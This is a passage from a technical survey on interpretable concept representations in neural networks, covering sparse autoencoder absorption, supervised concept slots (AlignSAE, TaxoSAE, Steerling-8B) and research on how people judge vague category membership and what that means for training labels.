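Nested sparsity limits, in which the SAE must reconstruct the state with 64 active latents, then 128 and so on, did best overall and gave the only deep hierarchy. Some of that depth may be repetition, because about 1,700 of the hierarchy's latents overlapped with a sibling by more than half. Links based on activity can also join concepts that aren't nested. One parent, apparently for the word "pool", had swimming pools and billiards among its children, probably because CLIP learned from captions. The 90% rule also excludes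 pairs in which the child has switched the parent off, so the graphs leave out the worst cases of absorption.

The remaining pairs showed what Grandien and colleagues call *soft* absorption, in which the parent stays on but weakens as the child gets stronger. This follows from the partial absorption described earlier. Let the state be $a+sd$, where $s$ is the strength of the evidence for "dog". An "animal" latent that measures along $a-\delta d$ then has the value $1-\delta s$. With $\delta=0.4$, it falls from 0.8 at $s=0.5$ to 0.2 at $s=2$, although the evidence for "animal" hasn't changed. For every method, parent and child were positively correlated on average but negatively correlated in a substantial number of families. Matryoshka training reduced hard absorption but was still prone to soft absorption. Grandien and colleagues suggest accepting more active latents in exchange for consistent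 hierarchies.

### Defining the concept before extracting it

SAEs have no definition of a concept against which to judge a latent. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, start from one. In their model a concept is a hidden variable $z_i$ with a fixed set of values, such as past or present tense, that helps to generate a text, and concepts may depend on one another in any way. They prove that the state $f(x)$ of a language model trained to predict the next word is approximately

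$$f(x)\approx A\,\big[\log p(z_1|x);\,\dots;\,\log p(z_\ell|x)\big]+b,$$

a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of the concepts given the text $x$. The main conditions are that the text nearly determines its concepts, and that the probabilities of the concepts differ little from one possible next word to another. The second of these seems doubtful for words such as "dog" and "teapot", which point to very different concepts.

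This gives a latent a definite target, the log-probability of its concept. A value of 0 then means that the concept is certainly present, whereas in an SAE it means that the latent is off. The method, ConCA, therefore drops the step that replaces negative values with zero, and applies its sparsity penalty to approximate probabilities instead of the latents.

On 27 concepts, ConCA's best latents had correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80 with estimates from labelled data, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for SAEs. This test used pairs of texts that differed in only one concept. Such pairs can't fully test nested concepts, because a text about a dog is always about an animal too. On 113 classification tasks with few examples, ConCA often did better than SAEs, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

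The definition excludes absorption, because a text about a dog is also about an animal, so $\log p(\text{animal}|x)$ must be near 0. But the sparsity penalty restores the incentive for absorption. Suppose a concept that is almost certainly absent has a log-probability of −5.

| Text about | Log-probability of "animal" | Log-probability of "dog" | "animal" − "dog" − 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a dog | 0 | 0 | −5 |
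| a cat | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| a teapot | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The last column is the log-probability of "animal except dog". It is a linear combination of the other two, so a linear decoder can use it in place of "animal" and reconstruct the state equally well. For a text about a dog, the penalty on the probabilities is 2 with "animal" and "dog", but 1 with "animal except dog" and "dog".

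## Binding named concepts to fixed slots in a language model

Sparse autoencoders learn their latents first, and people then have to work out which concept, if any, each one represents. One can instead start with a list of named concepts, reserve one latent (a *slot*) for each, and train each slot's value to match its concept.

### One slot per relation

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, tried binding concepts to fixed slots in GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. They invented 1,000 people with six facts each (birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city), trained GPT-2 to answer questions about them, and then froze its weights. The six concepts are the types of fact, so "Where was Angela Maddox Gates born?" belongs to "birth city". An autoencoder takes GPT-2's internal state at the end of the question as input and has six slots for the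 concepts plus 10,000 free latents.

In the first stage, the autoencoder learns to reconstruct the state, with no concept labels, for 100 passes through the data. In the second stage, it trains for another 500 passes on the sum of four terms:

- $\mathcal L_{\text{SAE}}$, the usual reconstruction error and sparsity penalty.
- $\mathcal L_{\text{align}}$, which is low when the slot of the labelled relation has a higher value than the other slots.
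- $\mathcal L_{\perp}$, the sum of the squared correlations between slots and free latents, with a weight of 0.01.
- $\mathcal L_{\text{val}}$, the error of a small network that tries to predict the first word piece of the answer from the slots, with a weight of 0.5.

The fourth term trains the slots to leak, in the sense defined for concept bottleneck models. To predict "Chicago", the "birth city" slot must carry more than the fact that the question asks for a birth city. In practice the slot learned little of this extra information. The error stayed at about 3.4 nats, equivalent to guessing among 30 equally likely word pieces.

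The method worked best at GPT-2's sixth layer, where the correct slot had the highest value for every test question and for 91.2% of questions with new wordings. To test whether the slots could control GPT-2's answers, Yang and colleagues asked about one relation while adding the decoder direction of another relation's slot to the model's internal state. They counted the swap as successful if GPT-2 gave the person's true value for the other relation. For example, when they asked for Grace Wendy Rivera's work city with the "university" direction added, GPT-2 answered "Florida International University", where she had studied.

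The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 94.8%, but its tables give 84.7%. The lower figure is probably right, because the error analysis lists 154 failures in roughly 1,000 swaps. In three quarters of the failures, GPT-2 still gave an answer of the right type, such as the wrong university. Strengthening the edit by multiplying the direction by 10 instead of 2 cut the success rate to 23%.

| Training | Right slot, new wordings | Successful swaps |
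|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 91.2% | 84.7% |
| Without $\mathcal L_{\text{align}}$ | 16.7% | 5.3% |
| Without $\mathcal L_{\perp}$ | 68.9% | 4.6% |
| Without $\mathcal L_{\text{val}}$ | 17.2% | 72.0% |

Without the correlation penalty, the free latents can keep a second copy of each relation, which editing the slot doesn't change. The last row is harder to explain, because guessing would be right 16.7% of the time and $\mathcal L_{\text{align}}$ alone should train the model to select the right slot.

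A harder test used 20 relations between people and questions that combine two of them, such as "Who is the friend of the report of Avery?" The correct slot ranked first at both steps every time, but swaps succeeded only 7.9% of the time, compared with at most 2.7% for an unsupervised autoencoder. Yang and colleagues attribute the low rate to editing one position in one layer, while GPT-2 draws on many positions to find the second person. This shows that a slot can perfectly indicate a concept and still give very little control over it.

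Härle and colleagues independently developed a similar method, G-SAE, which also ties chosen latents to labelled concepts. According to Yang and colleagues, G-SAE's evaluation measures how well a latent matches a single concept and does not include swaps.

### Why "dog" and "animal" can't both win

The alignment term passes the slot values through a softmax:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{align}}=-\ln p_{\text{label}}.$$

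This suits questions that ask for exactly one fact. But suppose the slots stand for "dog" and "animal" and the input is a text about a dog. Both concepts apply, but their probabilities can't both be close to 1. If the text has both labels, the loss is lowest when each gets probability one half, so the average loss over the two labels can't fall below $\ln 2\approx0.69$.

If a text is labeled only "dog", its most specific label, the loss can approach zero only if the "animal" slot falls far below the "dog" slot, so the "animal" slot stays low for dogs. This is absorption again, but caused by the labels instead of the sparsity penalty. A text that matches no listed concept, such as one about a teapot, is also a problem because the probabilities still sum to 1.

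The softmax also depends only on differences between slots. Values of 3 and 0 give the same probabilities as 103 and 100, so this term does not fix what a slot's value means by itself. This may be why the slots score low on the *mutual information gap*, which is the difference in how much information the two most informative slots give about a concept, divided by the uncertainty about that concept. The slots averaged 0.173 across the six relations, whereas six exact yes-or-no slots would score about 0.93.

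Leaving "animal" off the list doesn't solve the problem, because a free latent may learn it, and $\mathcal L_{\perp}$ then penalizes that latent. In the photo collection, exact latents for "dog" and "animal" have a correlation of 0.5. The correlation is zero only if the "animal" latent has the same average for dogs as for everything else. Of the photos without dogs, 37.5% show an animal, so a latent that is 1 for cats and 0 for teapots would have to average 0.375 for dogs instead of 1. The penalty's small weight limits the damage, but the penalty is still wrong for every free latent whose concept is correlated with a listed one.

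The largest test, which used 91 relations from FB15K, a collection of facts, included nested relations. One relation links a place to the places it contains, and another links a country to its second-level divisions, such as counties. A country contains its counties, so the second relation implies the first, but each question had only one label. The correct slot ranked first for 98.7% of the training questions and 75.7% of new ones. Yang and colleagues did not test swaps on this set.

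### Does the language model have these variables?

Yang and colleagues say that the one-to-one mapping comes from the supervised training objective and need not reflect the model's own structure. The swaps show that GPT-2 responds to the slot directions, but it could still store the six relations in some other arrangement.

Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026), in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, looked for such variables in two existing language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. They inserted part of the internal state for "Australia" into the state for "Amsterdam", so that the model would call Amsterdam a country, and checked whether other answers about Amsterdam, such as the country it belongs to, stayed the same. The best methods, which look for directions spread across the whole state, could change the category but only partly preserved the other answers. Some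 changes to those answers may be correct, though, because a country doesn't usually belong to another country. The test assumes that a thing's category can change without affecting its other properties, which isn't true of many categories.

### One autoencoder for each level

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TaxoSAE*, adapted the slots to nested concepts by giving each level of a taxonomy its own autoencoder. In their animal taxonomy, the first level has slots for 18 animals such as "cow", the second has slots for six classes such as "mammal", and the third has "vertebrate" and "invertebrate". For the question "How many years does a cow typically live?", training works as follows:

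1. The first autoencoder reads the language model's internal state. Its label is "cow", the only taxonomic label the question has.
2. A softmax turns the 18 animal slots into probabilities. The method adds these up within each class, and the class with the largest total becomes the label for the second level. If "cow" has 0.5, "bat" 0.2 and "eagle" 0.3, "mammal" wins with 0.7.
3. The second autoencoder reads the first one's reconstruction of the state and trains its "mammal" slot to win.
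4. The third level gets its label from the second in the same way.

Slots compete only within their own level, so "cow" and "mammal" can both be on, which removes the conflict between nested labels. Training encourages the link between levels but doesn't guarantee it, whereas the tree of softmaxes in *YOLO9000* ensured that a specific concept could never score higher than its parent. Each level has 10,000 free latents and 20 more slots for the property in question, such as lifespan. Each level also keeps AlignSAE's penalty on dependence between concept slots and free latents.

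The second taxonomy covers facts about people, with 18 relations such as "birth city", six groups such as "place of birth", and three broad groups such as "life places". The base model was again GPT-2, after training on the facts and on questions such as "Is a cow a mammal?" The table compares TaxoSAE with unsupervised autoencoders. For the unsupervised autoencoders, Guo and colleagues used labels to pick the best latent for each concept.

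| Test | People: TaxoSAE | People: unsupervised | Animals: TaxoSAE | Animals: unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right slot, specific concept | 100% | 77.9% | 84.3% | 60.7% |
| Right middle-level slot, same questions | 100% | 82.1% | 86.9% | 53.1% |
| Right slot, questions about middle-level concepts | 69.8% | 61.4% | 47.9% | 22.5% |
| Right slot, questions about top-level concepts | 87.8% | 63.7% | 50.6% | 43.2% |
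| Swap of a specific concept | 84.7% | 81.8% | 43.6% | 40.5% |
| Swap of a middle-level concept | 41.8% | 12.2% | 27.6% | 25.5% |

TaxoSAE is clearly better at indicating which concepts a question involves, even though it never trained on questions about the upper levels. Control improved much less, by two or three points except in middle-level swaps on the facts about people. The 2.1-point gain for middle-level animal swaps is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs (2.4). The 50.6% for top-level animal questions is no better than guessing between "vertebrate" and "invertebrate".

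Switching a concept off worked better. After Guo and colleagues turned down the slot for one animal, class, relation or group, GPT-2 correctly answered at most 2% of the questions about that concept and 91% to 100% of the others. When they switched off a class of animals using the unsupervised latents, GPT-2 correctly answered only 43% of the questions about other classes.

The test also included questions about 24 animals that had no slot. The second level chose the right class for 63.9% of these questions, compared with 26.0% for the unsupervised latents and 16.7% for guessing. The first level, which has no "none of these" option, usually chose a related animal, such as "cow" for a pig or "salmon" for a tuna. Its highest value was about half as large as for animals with a slot, so a threshold could catch many such cases.

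### Is the stack necessary?

Guo and colleagues also trained a flat version on the facts about people, with the slots for all three levels in a single autoencoder and a separate label for each level.

| Test | Flat | Stacked |
|---|---|---|
| Right slot, questions about middle-level concepts | 69.3% | 69.8% |
| Swap of a specific concept | 5.5% | 84.7% |
| Middle level matches the new concept after that swap | 0% | 100% |
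| Swap of a middle-level concept | 18.3% | 41.8% |
| Top level matches the new concept after that swap | 0% | 100% |

The flat version indicates concepts just as well as the stack, so supervision at each level is enough for that. The two differ greatly only after an edit, and the zeros follow from how the edit works. In the flat version, Guo and colleagues changed only the slots at the level of the swap, so if "birth city" becomes "employer", the slot for "place of birth" stays on. In the stack, the higher levels recompute their slots from the edited reconstruction.

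The 5.5% probably has the same cause, since the edited state describes a question about both an employer and a place of birth. This resembles the concept bottleneck model in which someone corrects "dog" to yes but leaves "animal" at no. A user who knows the taxonomy could also switch the parents in the flat version. Without that comparison, the experiment doesn't show that control requires a stack.

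The stack also passes edits only upward. Replacing "mammal" with "bird" at the second level updates "vertebrate" above it, but the "cow" slot below doesn't change because the first autoencoder still reads the original state. Turning "mammal" off should turn "cow" off, since every cow is a mammal.

### What the taxonomy has to look like

TaxoSAE allows each concept at most one parent, so "dog" could not belong under both "canine" and "domestic animal". Each training question has exactly one specific concept, and the softmax makes concepts at the same level mutually exclusive. Even the relations that Guo and colleagues chose as unseen examples aren't exclusive, since "son", "daughter" and "child" are all at the lowest level although every son is a child. Each label also either applies or doesn't, so the method doesn't cover borderline cases such as Hampton's car seats, which many people called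 chairs but not furniture.

Guo and colleagues list their small taxonomies as one limitation. They repeated the test about people on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a newer model with half a billion parameters. The methods ranked in the same order, but TaxoSAE's swap rates fell to 60.5% for specific concepts and 13.7% for middle-level ones. At other layers, the rates were as high as 76.2% and 36.5%. Yang and colleagues recommend AlignSAE for fields such as biomedicine and law, where official lists define the concepts, and leave vaguer concepts to future work.

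### Thousands of concepts from the start of training

Guide Labs, an AI company, has built a concept layer into Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model and the list of 33,732 concepts on which it trained.

The researchers built the concept list by having a language model attach short tags to 44 million text passages. A clustering algorithm sorted the 14 million different tags into 80,000 groups. The researchers then removed incoherent groups, merged near-duplicates, and trained a smaller network to label the whole training collection of 1.5 trillion tokens (word pieces).

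For each token, the concept layer splits the internal state $h$ into three parts:

$$h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j+\varepsilon,\qquad k_i=\sigma\big(f_i(h)\big).$$

$K_i$ is the direction of named concept $i$, and $k_i$ is its strength, between 0 and 1. The second sum covers a much larger set of unnamed concepts, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The model's score for each possible next token is linear in the whole expression, so it splits exactly into a contribution from each concept plus a remainder.

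Here $\sigma$ is a sigmoid, which treats each concept as a separate yes-or-no question, so "dog" and "animal" can both be near 1. Madsen and colleagues call some overlap and hierarchy "unavoidable" because knowledge doesn't divide cleanly. They placed the concepts in the Library of Congress's classification of books, up to nine levels deep, and used this tree to examine coverage and draw samples for a human study. However, the concept layer itself does not force "animal" to be active when "dog" is.

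Whether it does depends on the labels, which are incomplete because the labelling network caps the number of concepts per passage. A passage on "gradient clipping for recurrent networks", for example, might not get the label "machine learning". Yet the concept loss treats every unlabelled concept as absent. If the labels regularly omit the general concept when a specific one applies, the general concept's slot will learn to stay off on those passages, as in absorption.

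The labels are also noisy. A language model rated how relevant the assigned concepts were to new passages, and the average was 2.94 on a scale of 1 to 5. In the human study, annotators saw the words most typical of each of 100 concepts. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of their judgements and called 17% incoherent or noisy. When they rated names for 34 of the concepts, the automatic names scored higher than names written by other annotators (3.98 against 3.50 out of 5).

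### The cost in ability

The concept layer takes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. Madsen and colleagues report that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This comparison can't isolate how the concepts affect performance, because the models also differ in training compute and method. Steerling-8B learns to fill in masked tokens, whereas most language models learn to predict the next one.

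A cleaner comparison used models trained with and without the concept layer, with both kinds of training, over a thousandfold range of compute. The concept layer shifted the scaling trends by a small, fixed amount, and the penalty didn't grow with model size. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the remainder $\varepsilon$. This is much better evidence about the penalty than the GPT-2 tests can give, but it provides little evidence about whether people can use the slots to change what the model does.

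The one outside test of that is discouraging. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling-8B 400 patient cases, 144 of them with a hazard that needed action. The model caught 51 of the hazards. In the 200 cases that physicians had written, it caught 47 hazards and missed 85. For each case, the researchers chose the 20 concepts whose strengths differed most between caught and missed hazards, and set them to various values.

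| Concepts set to zero | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hazard-related concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Setting the hazard-related concepts to zero worked best of the five fixed strengths, which is surprising if these concepts help the model notice hazards. The difference from changing random concepts was not statistically significant. In another model, Qwen 2.5 7B, adding a single direction computed from caught and missed cases corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but lost 4 of the 65 caught ones.

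The test itself has weaknesses. Basu and colleagues describe all 33,732 concepts as medical, but only 8% belong to the medical branch of Guide Labs' taxonomy, so the 20 concepts chosen by their statistics may have had little connection to hazards. They published in March, five months before the Guide Labs paper, and may have tested an earlier version of the model. Triage may also depend on combinations of facts, such as a drug and a pregnancy, and a list of separate topics has no slot for these.

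## Vague concepts and the value a latent should take

A latent for "dog" should clearly be 1 for photos of dogs and 0 for everything else. A latent for "large" has no obvious value for a collie, because some people call collies large, others don't, and neither group is wrong. The right value depends on what this disagreement consists of, which psychologists have studied since the 1970s.

### How people judge borderline cases

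McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, gave 30 students 540 pairs such as "apple" and "fruit" and asked whether the first belonged to the second. The students answered the same questions again about a month later. They agreed that chairs are furniture and cucumbers are not, but they split over bookends, and on such items they often changed their answers. Overall, 17% of the answers went against the majority and 12% changed between sessions, according to Verheyen, White and Égré (2019), in *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*. Hampton, Dubois and Yeh repeated the exercise in 2006 and found rates of 19% and 10%.

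The students had opinions of their own but didn't always keep them. If everyone had a settled opinion, no answers would change when a question was asked again. If everyone instead answered a question at random with the same odds, and a share $q$ of people gave the minority answer, someone who answered twice would change their answer with probability $2q(1-q)$. With an average $q$ of 17%, between 17% and 28% of answers would change, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the questions. The observed 12% lies between these two cases.

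Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of the pairs and found that 324 of them received between 5% and 95% "yes" answers. The pairs were chosen to range from clear members to clear non-members, so this result is weak evidence of how often borderline cases come up in ordinary life.

People can disagree over a word because they draw the line at different points on the same scale, or because they use different scales. Verheyen and colleagues call these *degree vagueness* and *criterial vagueness*. Two people who think a sport requires physical effort may disagree about whether hiking takes enough. Someone who thinks a sport requires competition may reject hiking and accept chess.

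To see whether individuals also switch scales, Verheyen and colleagues asked 60 students about 132 items twice, a month apart. Answers changed on 16% of the questions about ordinary categories such as fish, and on 19% for categories such as things to rescue from a burning house. There were only eight items, including goldfish and hammers, on which no student changed their answer. A statistical model then sorted the students into groups with different criteria, separately for each session, and 73% of the students changed groups between sessions for at least one of the six categories. Many people therefore seem to have several meanings for a word and to use different ones at different times. The researchers had picked categories known to have competing criteria, so 73% is probably too high for words in general.

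Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, estimated how many versions of a concept a population holds. They recruited 1,799 people and assigned each one a single animal or politician. Someone assigned "finch" saw all 36 pairs of the other nine animals and chose which of the two was more similar to a finch. Each pair appeared twice, and people gave the same answer 88% of the time. A clustering method then grouped people with similar answers, favoring fewer groups and allowing for the 12% of inconsistent answers. It found 5 to 13 groups per animal and 9 to 19 per politician. The researchers extrapolated to the whole population with a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species, and got 5 to 50 versions per word. The chance that two random people belonged to the same group was 14% to 70% for animals and 13% to 33% for politicians. People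 were mostly unaware of these differences, and on most questions they expected about two thirds of others to agree with them, whatever the true share was.

A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered questions such as "Is a finch smart?", found similar numbers of groups. But neither experiment asked people which things are finches. Two people who disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin may still agree on which photos show finches. The study is therefore good evidence that people associate different things with a word, but weak evidence that their labels for a "finch" latent would conflict.

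The largest of these collections for photo labels is CIFAR-10H, from *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019). In that study, 2,571 people sorted 10,000 photos into ten categories such as "cat", "deer" and "truck", making 511,400 judgments, about 51 per photo. The photos are only 32 pixels wide, and the researchers chose them partly because people's answers vary more on blurry pictures. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from people not seeing clearly what is in the photo, rather than from uncertainty about where the category "cat" ends.

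### One collie and four accounts of vagueness

Suppose six of ten people say that the collie in a photo is large for a dog. All ten understand the question and know that the collie is 56 cm tall at the shoulder. Suppose also that competent speakers put the minimum height for a large dog anywhere between 50 and 60 cm, evenly spread. With these invented numbers, four accounts of vagueness all give the figure 0.6, but it has a different meaning in each.

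Any account of vague concepts has to deal with the *sorites paradox*. If a dog is large, it seems that a dog one millimetre shorter must be large too. Repeating this step enough times leads to the conclusion that a chihuahua is large.

Timothy Williamson, in *Vagueness* (1994), holds that one of these steps is false, because there is an exact height at which dogs become large, though nobody can find out what it is. On this view, the true value for the collie is 0 or 1, and 0.6 can only be the probability that it is 1. The main objection is that nothing seems to fix such a limit, since nobody chose one and usage doesn't single one out. Williamson replies that usage does fix the limit, in a way too complicated for anyone to trace. The limit would also have been slightly different if people had used the word slightly differently, so a correct guess about a dog close to it would be luck, which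 isn't knowledge. If nobody can know which side of the limit the collie falls on, the ten answers, split six to four, are weak evidence about it and so less useful for training.

Kit Fine and Hans Kamp proposed *supervaluation* in 1975. It counts a statement as true if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the line, and false if it is false on every one. The collie is large if the line is at 52 cm but not if it is at 58 cm, so "the collie is large" is neither true nor false, and the latent would have to be blank. *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) describes an extension by Kamp and Barbara Partee that gives a number, the share of acceptable lines on which the statement is true. For the collie this is $(56-50)/10=0.6$. This calculation requires the rule that if one dog counts as large, every taller dog does too. Without that rule, every borderline dog would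 be large in half of the possible ways of sorting them, so its number would always be 0.5.

Supervaluation has the odd consequence that "there is a height at which dogs become large" is true, because every acceptable line falls at some height, although this is not true of any particular height. Its defenders reply that the statement means only that the line falls somewhere, however one draws it. Hampton objects that the account replaces one unclear limit with two, because the borderline region also needs a top and a bottom. Defenders can answer that "acceptable" is itself vague, but this moves the problem up a level. Hampton also doubts that the method extends beyond concepts with a single scale. Dogs can be ordered by height, but tomatoes, avocados and olives can be ordered as fruit only by their similarity to typical fruit, which the account was meant to do without.

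In Lotfi Zadeh's *fuzzy logic*, from 1965, truth comes in degrees. "The collie is large" can be true to degree 0.6, with no further fact to discover. "Not large" then has degree $1-0.6=0.4$. An "and" takes the lower of the two degrees, and an "or" takes the higher, so "the collie is large and not large" has degree 0.4, although it looks like a contradiction. Hampton offers several replies to this objection. People may reject the phrase because of its form, without consulting their concept of "large", or the phrase may have readings on which it is partly true. Verheyen and colleagues support the second reply by citing several studies of how people respond to such "borderline contradictions".

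Another objection to degrees is that nobody can explain what would justify 0.85 rather than 0.91. Hampton answers that someone could have said the same about temperature before there were thermometers. A theory of how people judge similarity might eventually supply the scale.

The last possibility is that ten people have ten concepts of "large". Six apply to the collie and four don't, and a single latent can't stand for all of them. People also disagree with their own earlier answers, which is a difficulty for this view. Verheyen and colleagues would say that one person can also have several concepts for a word.

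The accounts give different results when a system combines the numbers. Suppose the photo also shows a 57 cm dog, which gets the value 0.7 by the same reasoning.

| Account | Value for the collie | "The collie is large and not large" | "The collie is large and the taller dog isn't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, unknown limit | 0 or 1, with probability 0.6 of being 1 | probability 0 | probability 0 |
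| True on every acceptable line | neither true nor false; true on 0.6 of the lines | false | false |
| Degrees of truth | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Ten concepts | 1 for six people, 0 for four | 0 for each person | 0 for each person |

The last column matters in practice. Someone who searches a photo collection for "a large dog next to one that isn't large" doesn't want a pair in which the supposedly large dog is the shorter one. Zadeh's rule gives this pair a score of 0.3, as if it were a partial match. A network that treats its latents as independent probabilities gives $0.6\times0.3=0.18$, which is slightly better but still wrong. To get zero, the system has to represent that the same cutoff for "large" applies to both dogs. People respect this kind of order. Hampton reports an experiment in which people judged pairs of colours between blue and purple, and only 8 of nearly 6,000 trials broke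 the order of the colours.

If 60% of people say that chess is a sport, Hampton warns against concluding that chess is a sport to degree 0.6. Each person may be unsure and say "yes" six times in ten, or 60% may be firmly convinced. Asking people again suggests a mixture of both. Users of a latent can avoid the dispute by treating its value as a forecast of how many people in a given population would call a given dog "large". They can check this forecast, but it describes the people who use the word as well as the dog.

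Membership also differs from typicality, which is how good an example something is. Nearly everyone agrees that both robins and penguins are birds, but robins are more typical. In Hampton's threshold model, both judgments depend on the same similarity to a typical bird. Typicality keeps rising with similarity, while membership stays at 0, climbs along an S-shaped curve through the borderline region, and then stays at 1. In Hampton's earlier reanalysis, typicality ratings predicted 86% of the variance in the share of "yes" answers about membership. The exceptions included whales and porpoises, which people accepted as fish less often than their typicality suggested. A latent that measures similarity, followed by an S-shaped function, can therefore reasonably model most membership judgments, but the raw latent shouldn't be read as membership.

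### What training does with the answers

Let $p$ be the model's value for "large" and $s$ the share of raters who say "large". The usual loss is

$$-s\ln p-(1-s)\ln(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $p=s$. With a *majority vote*, the designer replaces $s=0.6$ with 1, and training pushes the collie's value towards 1, the same as for a wolfhound. The vote is also unstable. If 60% of the population would say "large", a new panel of ten would have a majority for "not large" 17% of the time and a tie 20% of the time.

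With a *soft label*, the designer keeps $s=0.6$ as the target. An estimate of a 60% share has a standard error of about 15 percentage points with ten answers and about 7 with 51, the average number per photo in CIFAR-10H. A network can also average over similar photos, so training on one randomly drawn answer per photo leads to the same target in the long run.

Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on the photos in CIFAR-10H, using either soft or ordinary labels, and tested them on other collections. Soft labels raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on similar photos and from 49.4% to 51.4% on a deliberately different set, in which zebras counted as horses, for example. They also made the networks much less confident in their wrong answers and only slightly less confident in their right ones.

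The researchers then tested whether the gain came from using human answers or from any softening of the labels. They took networks trained on the standard CIFAR-10 labels and continued training them with different targets. The table shows the loss for one network, as defined above but extended to ten categories. Lower is better.

| Further training | Loss against people's answers | Loss against single labels, newly collected photos |
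|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| The original single labels | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Blends of two photos and their labels | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| People's average answers for the whole category | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| People's answers for that photo | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| One person's answer, drawn at random | 0.34 | 0.42 |

A network needs people's answers about individual photos to predict how people's answers about a photo will split. For predicting a single label, how the labels are softened matters less, and the blends, which involve no human judgment, did better here than the full soft labels.

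A soft label doesn't show who gave which answer. Ten people who are each 60% sure produce the same 0.6 as six firm "yes" answers and four firm "no" answers. *One output per rater* keeps the difference, because each output trains on only one person's answers. The average is still 0.6, but a user can see which people would call the collie large. This requires a record of who gave each label, and each person must label many photos. The original labels for the CUB bird photos don't include that record.

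The model that Verheyen and colleagues used to analyse their students suggests something more economical. In it, the probability that person $r$ says "yes" to item $i$ is

$$P(\text{yes})=F\big(\alpha\,(\beta_i-\theta_r)\big),$$

where $\beta_i$ is the item's position on a scale, $\theta_r$ is the person's limit, $\alpha$ sets how sharply the answers change near the limit, and $F$ is an S-shaped function that equals 0.5 when $\beta_i=\theta_r$. If all ten people judge dogs by height, one latent $\beta$ and ten limits are enough. That latent would be close to the dog's height, which isn't vague, and all the vagueness would be in the limits. If some people go by weight instead, a group of raters needs its own $\beta$, and "large" then has two latents. The researchers applied the model to questionnaires and did not train a network with it.

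Designers can also ask raters how sure they are. This *stated uncertainty* gives a soft label from a single person, but the number is ambiguous. A rater who answers "60%" may be unable to judge the dog's size from the photo, or may know its size exactly but be unsure whether to call it large.

### Vagueness, mistakes and missing evidence

In the collie example, everyone knew the dog's height and nobody made a mistake. With real labels, a six-to-four split can have several causes, and the right value for the latent depends on the cause.

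| Cause | What would settle it | Suitable value |
|---|---|---|
| Some raters made mistakes | more answers, or a check by a careful rater | close to 0 or 1 |
| The photo doesn't show enough | a better photo | a probability |
| The dog is a borderline case | nothing, unless someone sets a limit | the share of people who would say "large", or the dog's height |
| Raters use different criteria | asking what they mean | one value per criterion |

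The standard model of mistakes assumes that each photo has one true label and that each rater gets it wrong at random. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) uses a version in which rater $j$ has an error rate $\varepsilon_j$. Two raters disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so if both have an error rate of 10%, they disagree on $2\times0.1\times0.9=18\%$ of the photos.

Under this model, a vote of six to four for "large" gives odds of $(0.9/0.1)^{6-4}=81$ to 1 in its favour if both answers were equally likely beforehand, so the latent should be about 0.99. But the model would also produce a split this close on only about one photo in 90. If such splits are much more common among photos of medium-sized dogs than among those of wolfhounds and chihuahuas, random mistakes can't explain them, and the model would turn real borderline cases into confident labels. *Your Model is Overconfident,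 and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2025) likewise attributes disagreement to both mistakes and real ambiguity in language. It also notes that researchers disagree about whether a model's uncertainty matches the disagreement between people.

Missing evidence is a large part of the problem in the CUB bird photos. Most work on these photos gives every bird of a species the same concept labels, regardless of what the photo shows. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) compared these species labels with the labels that people gave to individual photos, and the two agreed in only 82% to 84% of cases. A model that described every photo perfectly would therefore score only 82% to 84% against the species labels. A typical cause of disagreement is that the bird's pose or a branch hides a feature of the species. Agreement hardly changed when the comparison kept only the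 labels that raters were certain about. Raters could be certain that a tail wasn't visible, so their certainty didn't mean that the species label matched the photo.

### Concept models with uncertain labels

Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, tested how plain bottleneck models and concept embedding models perform when the people correcting them are unsure. In the first tests they simulated this uncertainty on chest X-rays and on pictures of handwritten digits that the model had to add up. Models trained on definite labels lost much of the benefit of corrections even when the uncertainty was small. Training with uncertain labels made the models more robust, but too much uncertainty in the labels made them worse.

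Raters of the bird photos marked each answer as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". A model needs these labels as numbers, but nobody knows what number a rater had in mind for "probably". Collins and colleagues tried several values, and the choice sometimes greatly changed the accuracy after corrections. A rater may also be unsure whether a beak is dagger-shaped or pointed but certain that it isn't rounded, and spreading the doubt over every beak shape made corrections much less useful.

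Corrections worked much better when the researchers replaced one rater's uncertain answer with the average for the whole species. An average is the same for every photo of a species, so entering it as a correction also gives the model information about which species the photo shows, even if the photo hides the feature. The improvement therefore doesn't show that averages describe a photo better.

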